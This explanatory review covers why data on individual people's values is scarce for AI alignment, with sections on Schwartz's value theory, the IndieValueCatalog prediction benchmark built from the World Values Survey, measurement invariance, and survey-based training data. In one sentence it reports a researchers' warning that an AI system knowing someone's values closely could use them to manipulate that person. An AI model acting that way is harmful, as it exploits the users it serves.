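# Why data on individual people's values is scarce, and what survey questions miss

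## What a record of one person's values is, and who needs it

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people care about. Most of its recent work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. People now ask these programs whether to leave a job, how to answer a difficult relative, or what to do about a marriage. Such questions have no single right answer, because good advice for one person can be bad advice for another who cares about different things. To tailor its advice, an AI system needs information about what each person cares about.

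A person-level record contains many pieces of evidence about one person's values (answers, choices, reasons), ideally from different situations and dates. The person may appear under a code instead of a name, but the pieces have to stay linked. If ten thousand strangers each give one answer, their answers show what a population thinks, but not which opinions go together in the same person.

Developers of AI assistants want such records because users ask assistants to handle personal matters. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) mentions people who have a chatbot write to their boss, appeal an insurance claim or advise on a break-up. An assistant with a wrong idea of what its user cares about will misrepresent her when it writes in her name. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) adds mental health chatbots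 and recommendation systems to these examples. Some social scientists want the records to build digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's data and answer new questions as that person would. Sceptics who doubt that a model can understand a person need the records too, because they have to compare the model's answers with the person's own.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

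AI researchers use the word "values" loosely. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and reports that most never define the term and use preferences as a proxy for it. Psychologists have been more careful. Several AI researchers have adopted the theory of Shalom Schwartz, who describes values in *Understanding values* (2022) as desirable goals that go beyond any specific action or situation and serve as standards for judging both. Everyone holds many values, but people rank them differently.

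An attitude is narrower than a value. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe it as a like or dislike of anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. A preference is a comparison, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) writes as "A prefers X to Y", so someone can dislike both X and Y and still prefer X.

Suppose a woman says that honesty matters greatly to her. That is a value, and she applies it to friends, tax returns and politicians. She also dislikes blunt colleagues, which is an attitude towards particular people and their manner. She would rather share an office with a tactful colleague than with a blunt one, which is a preference. One evening she phones her father, who is seriously ill, and tells him that the doctors sounded hopeful, although they did not.

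None of this proves that she was insincere about honesty. Schwartz holds that almost any act bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what a person does. During the call, honesty competed with her wish to spare a frightened man. Someone who knew only about the call might conclude that honesty means little to her, while someone who had only her questionnaire would probably predict that she tells her father the truth. Even someone with both would need to know her reasons before guessing whether she would also lie to a healthy father or a sick colleague.

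Preferences are ambiguous in a similar way. She may prefer the tactful colleague because she values kindness, or because the blunt one eats lunch at his desk. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats this as a general defect of preference data, because preferences bundle values indiscriminately with other signals. Smart and colleagues trace the reliance on preferences to economics, and in particular to revealed preference theory, which infers people's goals from their observed behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the resulting approach "preferentist" and argue against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. A preference can still be evidence about a value, but it takes several preferences, from different situations, to rule out other explanations.

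### From the average to the single person

The standard method of aligning a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns from their picks to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The score usually depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is asking.

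Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that pooling raters' preferences assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference, so disagreement among raters counts as noise. If 60 of 100 raters like frank medical advice and 40 want it softened, the pooled score favours frankness and all 100 get frank advice. Pooling does little harm on questions of fact. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, say the failure occurs in subjective matters such as career advice and social dilemmas, where the model's single stance may suit the average rater but not the person in the conversation.

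Researchers responded with pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three versions, which would respond differently if someone asked whether to move an ageing mother into a care home. An Overton-pluralistic model (after the "Overton window", the range of opinion a public considers acceptable) gives all the reasonable answers. A distributionally pluralistic model matches a population: if 70% of the population would say yes, 70% of the model's answers are yes. A steerable model answers from a stated perspective, such as that of a religious tradition or a school of philosophy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, since developers can steer a model towards one user's values as well as a culture's.

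Most of the early work focused on groups defined by demographics, cultures or personality types that researchers had chosen beforehand. Jiang and colleagues object that this sorts people into fixed categories and obscures their individual differences.

A small example illustrates their objection. Two women are 45, Polish and Catholic. One thinks divorce is never justifiable, and the other is divorced and glad of it. A model given only age, country and religion receives the same input for both. If it predicts a single answer, it is wrong about at least one of them, and if it predicts percentages, they are the same for both women.

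*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses notation that separates predictions about a population, a group and an individual. Without information about the rater, a model can only estimate P(y | x), the probability of response y to question x across everybody. With demographic data d, it can estimate P(y | x, d). Predicting an individual's responses means estimating P(y | x, r), where r is one particular rater. Averaging over the individuals in a group gives the group's distribution, but the individual distributions can't be recovered from that average.

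Defenders of groups can reply that age, country and religion are too few attributes. Because people within a country disagree widely, *DVMap* (2026) combines several demographic attributes and looks for combinations whose members largely agree. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) keeps the groups and models several perspectives within each. Both are reasonable ways to estimate how opinion divides in a population. For advising one person, though, finer groups have a limit, because each added attribute leaves fewer people in the group. Eventually the group contains one person and its average is her own record, which somebody still has to collect.

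Researchers disagree about how much large groups explain people's values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, as well as scholars who defend nations as powerful cultural units. The case for individual records does not depend on which side is right. Hanel and colleagues say that any large group contains people with very different priorities, and this can be true even of a nation that strongly shapes its citizens.

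Individualistic alignment extends pluralistic alignment to individual people. Jiang and colleagues, who propose it, use "individualistic" to mean specific to one person, without implying individualism. They want a model to infer a person's values from what that person has expressed, without predefined categories, and apply them to new cases. They also warn that a system that knows someone's values closely could use them to manipulate that person.

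### Two separate shortages

Jiang and colleagues write that rich data about individuals is scarce, and that the survey data they used instead consists of static, abstract questions. Their dataset, which converts the World Values Survey into some 93,000 individual records, by their account only partly relieves the scarcity, and it uses the same questions. More respondents and longer questionnaires would ease the scarcity but would not make the questions less abstract.

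A static item is a survey question with fixed wording and fixed answer options, which researchers ask without follow-up questions or a specific situation. An example is "How important is honesty in your life: very, rather, not very, not at all?" The respondent cannot ask "honesty towards whom?", and the researcher cannot ask why she hesitated. Her tick beside "very important" is a self-report, meaning what people say about themselves, whereas the phone call to her father is conduct, meaning what others can observe them do. Self-report has limits even when people answer in good faith. Schwartz holds that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously, so a respondent may be describing something she has seldom noticed influencing her decisions.

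Abstraction is also a problem, because two respondents can give equality the highest rating and have different duties in mind. Hanel and colleagues describe research in which people thought of situations where equality was relevant. Some pictured treating all their children alike, others equal pay for women and men, and others the abolition of racism.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh see more merit in general measures. They argue that a user's behavior in particular conversations is fragmentary and tied to the occasion, whereas a stable profile of values carries over to situations nobody has recorded. This is a serious argument, and it should be at least partly right if values transcend situations. But the profile still has to be applied to particular cases. Their system multiplies the user's score on each of 19 values by a relevance figure of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the question at hand, then steers the answer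 towards the two values with the highest products. Because the relevance figure comes from the text of the question, it is the same for a user who thinks honesty has no place at a sickbed and for one who thinks it matters most there. A record that included situations could capture that difference.

This is roughly what Jiang and colleagues want when they call for "ecologically valid" data from real interactions. Ecological validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects how people think and act in ordinary life. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for a correlation between a sensory cue and the object it signals, and *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* criticizes how its meaning now shifts from field to field. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, an acoustics paper, offers a usable breakdown: whether the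 participants represent the people of interest, whether the conditions represent the real ones, and whether the task prompts similar thinking. If a researcher wants to know about the children of dying parents, a laboratory question about lying to the sick, which a student answers for course credit, does badly on all three counts. An interview with the daughter on the evening of her call does much better.

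### What a good prediction has to beat

Researchers often test a record by hiding some of the person's answers and having a model predict them from the rest. The percentage the model gets right means little without knowing how well a simple method would have scored and how consistent the person's answers are.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. If 70 people in 100 call family "very important", a program that predicts that answer for all of them is right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. A model that reaches 72% on the same question is two percentage points better than the baseline.

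Retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when researchers ask them the same question again. Suppose the woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions in March and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. A model that correctly predicts 72 of the March answers has reached 90% of her own consistency (72 divided by 80). That sounds far better than 72%, but both figures describe the same performance. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in their work on value profiles that an individual has a single correct answer to predict only to the degree that she is consistent with herself.

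Retest agreement is a benchmark for predicting a person's answers, but a model can exceed it. If someone says yes to a question with probability 0.8 on every occasion, independently of her earlier answers, two of her answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes is right with probability 0.8.

### Six properties for comparing records

Attempts to record one person's values vary widely in method, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show most of the differences. They can be compared on six properties.

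| Property | What to ask | What it would mean for the woman and her father |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of topics | How many areas of life does the record cover? | Family, work, money and faith, instead of politics alone |
| Depth per person | How much evidence is there on each person? | Hundreds of answers with her reasons, instead of five ticks |
| Situational context | Does the record show the circumstances of an answer or choice? | Her father was ill and frightened, and had asked her directly |
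| Observed conduct | Does the record contain what the person did? | What she told him on the phone |
| Repetition over time | Does the same person appear again later? | Her views on honesty before his illness and a year after it |
| Lawful access | May other researchers obtain the data and use it? | She has consented to sharing, under terms that protect her |

A record can be strong on one property and weak on another. Three hundred answers about party politics have depth but hardly any breadth. A log of purchases contains conduct, but without context a reader cannot tell whether someone spent little out of thrift or poverty. Repetition matters because one evening's answers may reflect that evening's mood, and because values can change, which makes an old record out of date.

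Lawful access tends to conflict with most of the others. Removing a name gives reasonable protection to someone who ticked five boxes, but much less to someone whose record contains her job, her quarrels and her father's diagnosis, because anyone who knows the family could recognise her. The record also contains information about her father, who never agreed to take part.

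## The World Values Survey read as 93,000 individual records

The World Values Survey is an international research project that interviews people about religion, family, work, trust, politics and morals. According to *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026), it covers seven waves over several decades, in more than 120 societies representing over 94.5% of the world's population. Social scientists mostly use the results to compare countries or to follow a country over time. Jiang and colleagues instead kept each respondent's answers together as an individual record and named the collection IndieValueCatalog.

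### Who answers the survey, and when

In each country, the organisers draw a nationally representative sample, typically of 1,200 people or more. Trained interviewers question them face to face using a standard questionnaire, translated where necessary. For the latest round, the organisers shared a core questionnaire with the European Values Study, a similar project that covered Europe while the World Values Survey covered the rest of the world. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue in *PLURAL* that hiring annotators could not feasibly match this combination of scale and rigour.

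Each wave interviews new respondents, so researchers can compare Japan across waves but can't track how one Japanese person's values change. The waves are five to ten years apart, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026) still treats the 2017 to 2022 wave as the most recent, so some of the answers that researchers now feed to language models are nine years old.

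The data is easy to obtain for such personal material. Researchers can get it for free, under a licence that forbids them to pass it on. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* warns that the answers are highly sensitive and that earlier work on training models with them does not discuss privacy. The warning seems fair, since a record can combine someone's birthplace, occupation, household size and religion with their views on sex and politics.

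### From a ten-point scale to a sentence

Some questions in the questionnaire offer four answers, others a scale from 1 to 10 or a choice among priorities. Jiang and colleagues turned all of them into first-person statements because they expected language models to work better with natural sentences in a uniform format.

In Question 158, for example, the interviewer reads out the claim that science and technology are making our lives healthier, easier and more comfortable, and the respondent picks a number from 1 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). In the "refined" version of the dataset, Jiang and colleagues map the ten numbers onto four statements, which differ in direction and strength. In the "polar" version, they merge statements that point the same way, which leaves one statement of agreement and one of disagreement. If the dividing line is the middle of the scale, the polar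 version gives the same statement to someone who chose 6 and someone who chose 10, although the first is nearly indifferent and the second agrees completely.

Other questions lose different amounts of detail. The refined version keeps seven levels of attendance at religious services, from more than once a week to practically never, and the polar version keeps three. In all, 253 questions become 929 refined or 567 polar statements. The 93,279 respondents answered an average of 242 questions each, about 22.6 million answers in total. Another 31 questions, about respondents' backgrounds, become statements such as "I'm an immigrant to this country", which researchers can show to a model or withhold.

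The number of questions varies widely by topic. There are 45 on social values and stereotypes and 44 on trust and membership of organisations, compared with six each on economic values and on science and technology.

### The prediction task

Jiang and colleagues set aside 800 respondents for testing. For each of them a model receives between 50 and 200 of the person's statements, then has to pick the person's statement on 39 other questions, three from each of 13 topics. They repeat this with three sets of 39 questions. One person's accuracy is

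accuracy = correct predictions ÷ (3 × 39)

so if the model gets 78 of the 117 predictions right, the score for that person is 66.7%. The overall figure is the average over the 800 people. (Three topics have only six questions each, so their third set repeats the first, and the 117 predictions concern 108 different questions.)

The known statements often cover the same topic as the one being predicted. A model predicting whether someone believes in hell may already have her answer about life after death. This makes the test easier than predicting her answers about an area of life the record leaves out.

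A second measure, the Value Inequity Index, measures how much a model's accuracy varies between demographic groups. For each demographic dimension, such as income, Jiang and colleagues compute the accuracy within each group and take the standard deviation across the groups. If accuracy is 60% for low, 63% for middle and 66% for high incomes, the standard deviation is about 2.4 points. The index is the average of these standard deviations over all dimensions. (The paper's text gives 13 dimensions, but its breakdown lists 16, and the averages fit 16.) Llama-3.1-70B and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o both reached 63.7% accuracy, but the index was 1.94 for Llama and 2.87 for GPT-4o. For the August version of GPT-4o, the standard deviation was 5.67 points across continents and 0.50 between the sexes.

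A low index is only good if accuracy is high, because a program that guesses at random performs almost equally well for everybody. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, make the same point about their own index and report it beside accuracy. They had models estimate the distribution of answers for demographic groups in 59 countries, and the estimates were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries.

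### The results of 2024

The ten models that Jiang and colleagues tested in 2024 scored between about 55% and 65%. The table compares GPT-4o (August version) with some much simpler methods and with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model they trained on the survey.

| Method | Information about the person | Polar | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | None | 54.8% | 33.1% |
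| GPT-4o | Demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 200 value statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Majority baseline | None | 64.95% | 48.7% |
| Matching with similar respondents | 200 value statements | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 200 value statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

None of the ten models did as well as the majority baseline, which predicts the most common answer for every person. GPT-4o, when given 200 of the person's own statements, scored slightly below this baseline in the polar version and 13 points below it in the refined one.

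The 200 statements did help GPT-4o, raising its polar score by almost nine points. Without any information about the person, it scored ten points below the baseline, which comes from counting tens of thousands of survey answers. GPT-4o had no such counts, and the gap suggests that it had a poor idea of what people commonly answer. It was bad at estimating the average and moderately good at adjusting for the individual, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two.

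The records contain enough information for the matching method to beat the majority baseline by nearly nine points. The method finds the respondents who share the most known answers with the person and takes a majority vote among the closest group, which involves no understanding of values. The trained model gains one more point. Jiang and colleagues stress that it did so with data from only 1,600 people per question, while the matching method searched about 92,000. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because they drew people separately for each of the 253 questions, so the model could have learned from many more than 1,600 people overall.

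The gains also depend heavily on the topic. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37% without statements to 73% with them on religion, and from 54% to 72% on trust. On happiness and economic values it did no better with 200 statements than with none, so even a long record can be little help in predicting what someone thinks about taxes or wages. Some answers do help predict answers on other topics. Given only nine answers about religion, GPT-4o predicted answers about ethical norms with 74% accuracy, against 79% when given 20 answers about ethical norms themselves.

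Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics cannot substitute for individual values. Their GPT-4o results support this only weakly. GPT-4o scored 60.3% with demographics alone and 60.6% with 50 value statements, and in the refined version it did better with demographics than with 200 value statements. The trained models provide stronger evidence. A model trained and tested on demographics reached 67.4%, about two and a half points above the majority baseline, while one trained and tested on value statements reached 73.5%.

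### Later models and methods

All these scores come from models at least two generations out of date. Later studies changed the questions, the scoring or the information about the person, so their figures can't be compared directly with these to measure how much newer models have improved on the original test.

The closest successor, *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), is harder in one respect, because it removes a whole topic from each respondent's record before asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, to predict the answers on it. The test covered 480 respondents from 12 countries. The model scored 52.1% when given statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog, and 57.4% when given summaries of each topic that it had written from the viewpoint of a sociologist. The summaries raised the score by 13.7 points in Britain but only 0.1 in Egypt. *ExpertIVS* counts a prediction as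 correct if it falls in the same range as the true answer, so its percentages can't be compared with those of 2024. Its most impressive figure, 90.8%, comes from a test in which the summaries covered the answers to be predicted, so it measures how well the summaries preserve those answers.

Newer models still do badly with demographics alone. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models, giving them each respondent's age group, sex, education, country and type of settlement. The models' predictions were compared with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same attributes. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, all four models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table. The models also exaggerated how much group membership matters. In an American survey that the paper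 also used, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models were no better in this respect. The paper limits its conclusion to demographic prompts and makes no claim about richer records.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with richer profiles. The models received demographic, economic and attitudinal details of 93,901 respondents and predicted each person's life satisfaction. Within income groups, the real answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points. The predictions varied 24% less for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 60% less for GPT-5.6 Luna. Like the real answers, the predictions varied more among poorer people than among richer people.

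Some narrowing of the predictions is correct, though it looks like a failure to recognise individuals. A best guess leaves out whatever the profile cannot explain. If a profile accounts for 16% of the variance in satisfaction, ideal guesses have only 40% of the real standard deviation (the square root of 0.16), and GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had this spread. The spread therefore doesn't show how accurate the predictions are for each person, but it matters to anyone who wants simulated people to differ as much as real ones.

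Part of the trouble may come from the way developers turn a language model into an assistant. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 21 of one respondent's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict the next. Models with ordinary assistant training scored 39.4% to 40.6%, slightly below the raw versions of the same models. The probabilities they assigned were much worse. The raw Gemma model gave the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 22%, and the assistant version about 2% (assuming the reported losses use natural logarithms). The researchers suspect that assistant training creates strong expectations that a few examples of someone's answers can't override. Their alternative trains a model on many sequences of answers, each from one source such as a single person, and corrects it only on the answers. Models trained this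 way did modestly better, scoring 41.7% to 44.3% and giving better probabilities.

Value profiles are another way to represent a person. In their work on this method, Sorensen and colleagues have one language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model receives only the description and predicts the person's other ratings. To see how much the description loses, they compare prediction errors:

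information preserved = (error with nothing − error with profile) ÷ (error with nothing − error with the original ratings)

If the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the original ratings and 0.86 with the profile, the profile preserves 70% of the information in the ratings (0.14 ÷ 0.20). The best profiles preserved more than 70% on all four large datasets, which contained opinions, moral judgments and ratings of offensive language. They were more informative than demographics on every dataset that had both, except one of American political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong clue. The World Values Survey was not among the datasets. A profile loses some accuracy, but the person it describes can read it and object to it, which would be hard to do with 242 separate answers.

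### What a single interview leaves out

The trained model predicts 74.7% of answers correctly, but the survey data can't show why it gets the rest wrong. Nobody asked these respondents the same questions again, so their retest agreement, the share of answers they would repeat, is unknown. The model may have learned nearly everything there is to learn if that share is about 75%, but it misses a great deal if the share is 95%. Other studies, including the one with two-hour interviews, have measured retest agreement by going back to their participants.

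The polar format probably adds to the noise. Someone who wavers between 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale has barely changed her mind, but if the scale is split between those numbers, the conversion records opposite opinions. Better models cannot remove this error. It might help to score predictions by their distance from the original number, or to use only questions on which people take a clear side.

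The records also lack specific situations. A respondent can agree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, but the questionnaire does not specify how ill the parents are or what she would have to give up to care for them, and it does not record her reasons for agreeing.

The survey's only data on conduct are self-reports, such as how often respondents attend religious services and whether their families have gone without food. Nobody checks these answers, and respondents give them at home to a stranger, whose presence may affect what they admit. Measuring how far answers about values agree with behaviour requires studies that observe both.

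### Whether the same answer means the same thing everywhere

The matching method treats a respondent in Egypt and one in Canada as similar if they give many of the same answers. This assumes that the answers mean the same thing in both countries. Survey researchers call the relevant property measurement invariance, and they usually define it with a simple equation:

answer = a + b × value + error

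Here "value" is the strength of the underlying value, b is how strongly the answer depends on it, and a is the starting point. If b is the same in every country, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things, such as education. They can compare average levels of the value only if a is also the same.

Suppose people in one country are embarrassed to approve of divorce in front of a stranger, so they rate its acceptability at 4, while equally tolerant people in another country rate it at 6. If a respondent from each country answers 5, the one from the first country is more tolerant.

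Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the survey's best-known value scales for invariance and found little of it outside a small group of rich democracies. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) replied in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* that such tests rest on a misunderstanding of the scales. They argue that an index of values can combine different elements, much as a price index combines bread and rent, and that these elements need not rise and fall together in every country. They add that where nearly everyone answers at one end of a scale, there is too little variation for strong correlations, so the scales fail the tests for a mathematical reason. They also point out that national averages correlate with other national characteristics, such as democracy, as theory predicts.

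Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reject these arguments in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They argue that Welzel's side does not adequately justify treating values like a price index. Statistical methods for ordered answer categories can handle answers that pile up at one end. A measure can also correlate with a national characteristic as expected and still be biased, because the bias may itself be related to that characteristic.

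Welzel's last argument, even if it is right, is the least helpful one for individual records. An average over 1,200 people can be informative even when many of the single answers are not, because individual quirks partly cancel out, but they don't cancel out in one woman's record.

The reference-group effect is a more specific reason for doubt. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, argue that people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, yet questionnaires did not show this. The measured difference grew when the researchers told participants whom to compare themselves with. A Japanese respondent who calls herself only moderately devoted to her family may mean moderately devoted by Japanese standards. Questions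 about countable things should suffer less from this, since "once a week" is the same frequency everywhere.

A model can still predict which answer someone will pick. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model on each continent, and these mostly did best or second best on people from their own continent. A model trained on the whole world did as well or better everywhere, so patterns among answers are evidently similar enough across continents for pooled data to help. But even a model that predicted every answer correctly might not show how strongly two people from different countries hold a value, and an assistant would need to know that before applying one person's pattern to the other.

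### Survey answers as training data

Despite these defects, researchers keep using value surveys because the alternatives cover much less of the world. Agarwal and colleagues note that PRISM, a well-known collection of ratings of chatbot answers, spans 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants come from the United States and Britain. The combined data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study include 156,658 people from 92 countries and territories.

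PLURAL attempts to make those answers usable for training assistants. Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept only questions about what people ought to do or value, which left 41 of 59 groups of related questions. A language model then received a respondent's background and answers to one group of questions, and wrote a realistic request for advice, a reply that fits those answers and a reply that conflicts with them. If the respondent rated family above work, for instance, the request might be about a promotion that takes up weekends. A second step expanded the replies to the length people expect from a chatbot. This process produced about 500,000 such triplets.

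Agarwal and colleagues used the individual records to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries. They tested the versions on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, which describes national cultures on nine dimensions. Training reduced the distance between the model's profile and the country's real one by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. To check that the survey answers mattered, they also generated Indian training data from invented personas. With equal amounts of data, training on the personas reduced the distance by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the survey answers. Evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan, who did not know which model was which, chose the trained model's reply as more typical of their country about two times in three.

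This is good evidence that survey answers contain something a model can learn. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because every test of the trained models was about a country. Even at that level, the adapted models kept only about 18% of the variation among the real national profiles. A simpler training method kept 30%, so the loss doesn't come entirely from the data.

The triplets also look more realistic than they are. The language model made up their promotions, relatives and weekends, which aren't in the questionnaire. The respondent never saw the dilemma, so the "preferred" reply is the model's guess about what she would want to hear.

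## Value questionnaires and hypothetical choices checked against conduct

Psychologists have asked since the 1930s whether people do what they say they would do. In *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934), Richard LaPiere described travelling around the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese prejudice. Only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask the same places whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. The comparison has serious flaws, because only about half the places replied, and whoever answered the letter may not have served the couple. The letter also asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff had met two polite, well-dressed guests, often accompanied by a white American. Value questionnaires share this last problem, because they ask about people's goals in general,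 but people act in particular circumstances.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The best-known value questionnaires come from Schwartz. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) describes his model as the most widely used in psychological research. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) derives values from three universal requirements, which are people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with each other, and the need for groups to survive. The ten values in his original theory are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

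The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both, and values on opposite sides conflict. Paragliding can serve both excitement and pleasure, but hardly safety, which lies across the circle from excitement. Two broad conflicts organise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (one's own success and power) against self-transcendence (the welfare of others). The theory therefore predicts how all ten values relate to a behaviour. Religiosity, for example, has its highest correlation with tradition, lower correlations with tradition's neighbours, and its lowest with hedonism.

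*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) compares the circle of values to a colour wheel, which can be divided into as many segments as are useful. It divides the circle into 19 values because some of the original ten mixed different concerns. Security, for instance, covered both a person's own safety and the stability of society. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for society's stability strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict it at all.

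Even 19 values can be too few for a particular decision. Honesty has no scale of its own. The closest value is benevolence-dependability, which means being a reliable and trustworthy member of one's group. The theory places it next to benevolence-caring, which means devotion to the group's welfare, and treats the two as compatible. They usually are, but they conflicted in the woman's phone call to her father, and high scores on both don't show which she would put first.

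### How the questionnaires score one person

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 57 abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", each with a short explanation. Respondents pick their most and least important values, then rate the others on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This assumes that people have already put their values into words. The survey worked less well with adolescents and less educated people, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which does not mention values.

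The revised version contains 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each of the 19 values. One description for hedonism is "It is important to her to have a good time". Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six options indicate some similarity, because most people think having values is desirable and rarely reject one. Schwartz reports that 90% of respondents finish in four to eight minutes.

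The score for a value is the mean of its three ratings. People use the scale differently, however, and someone who gives high ratings to everything has not revealed what matters most to her. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores, which means subtracting the respondent's own average:

centred score = mean of the value's 3 ratings − mean of all 57 ratings

Suppose the woman's average over all 57 descriptions is 4.70, and her brother, who is more sparing with high numbers, averages 3.60.

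| Value | Her ratings | Her score | Her centred score | His ratings | His score | His centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence-caring | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | +0.97 | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | +1.07 |
| Conformity-interpersonal (not upsetting others) | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | −0.03 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | −0.93 |
| Achievement | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | −0.37 | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | +0.73 |

Both give achievement the same ratings, which are below her average and above his. He scores lower than she does on caring, but his caring score is slightly further above his own average than hers is above her own.

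Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) point out in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that centred scores sum to about zero, so a rise in one value's score lowers the others' scores even if the person cares about them as much as before. Centring also removes any real difference between someone who cares intensely about many things and someone who cares about little.

Three ratings per value are also few. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how closely the three ratings agree. Schwartz gives an average alpha of 0.72 for the 19 values, which may be good enough for comparing groups but leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. If scores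 on a value have a standard deviation of 0.9 points across people, the typical error in a single score is 0.9 × √(1 − 0.72), or about 0.48 points. The woman scored 4.33 for achievement, but her true score could easily be 3.8 or 4.8. Researchers who check a model against these scores, as Yun and colleagues did with values inferred from chats, have the same error in their benchmark.

The scores can also shift with what the respondent has just been doing. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults write advice on other people's dilemmas and complete a third of the questionnaire after each one. Before the second dilemma, some participants spent up to ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any value, while the others read a fixed text. Compared with the readers, those who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points towards values centred on their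 own interests. The difference had almost disappeared after the next dilemma. Scores from a single session can therefore reflect the concerns of the past half hour as well as lasting priorities.

Schwartz deliberately omits situations from his questionnaires, in keeping with his definition of values. He notes that people's priorities at work or with their families may vary around their general ones, and that researchers can measure these specific priorities by changing the instructions. The standard scores describe what someone cares about overall, and researchers need other evidence to find out how that person acts on it.

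### How closely the scores follow behaviour

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) chose behaviours that should express each of the ten original values and asked people how often they performed them. Watching thrillers, for example, was meant to express stimulation. To avoid relying only on self-reports, they also had partners and acquaintances rate the participants' behaviour. Stimulation and tradition correlated strongly with the matching behaviours; hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction correlated moderately; and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence correlated only marginally.

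Their explanation is that social norms hide part of the influence of values. Most people help a friend who is ill, whether out of devotion or because everyone expects it, so how much they help is a poor measure of how much they value caring. Nobody has to watch thrillers, so the people who do are mostly those who enjoy excitement. If this is right, value scores predict behaviour least well when it involves duties towards family and friends, which people often ask an assistant about.

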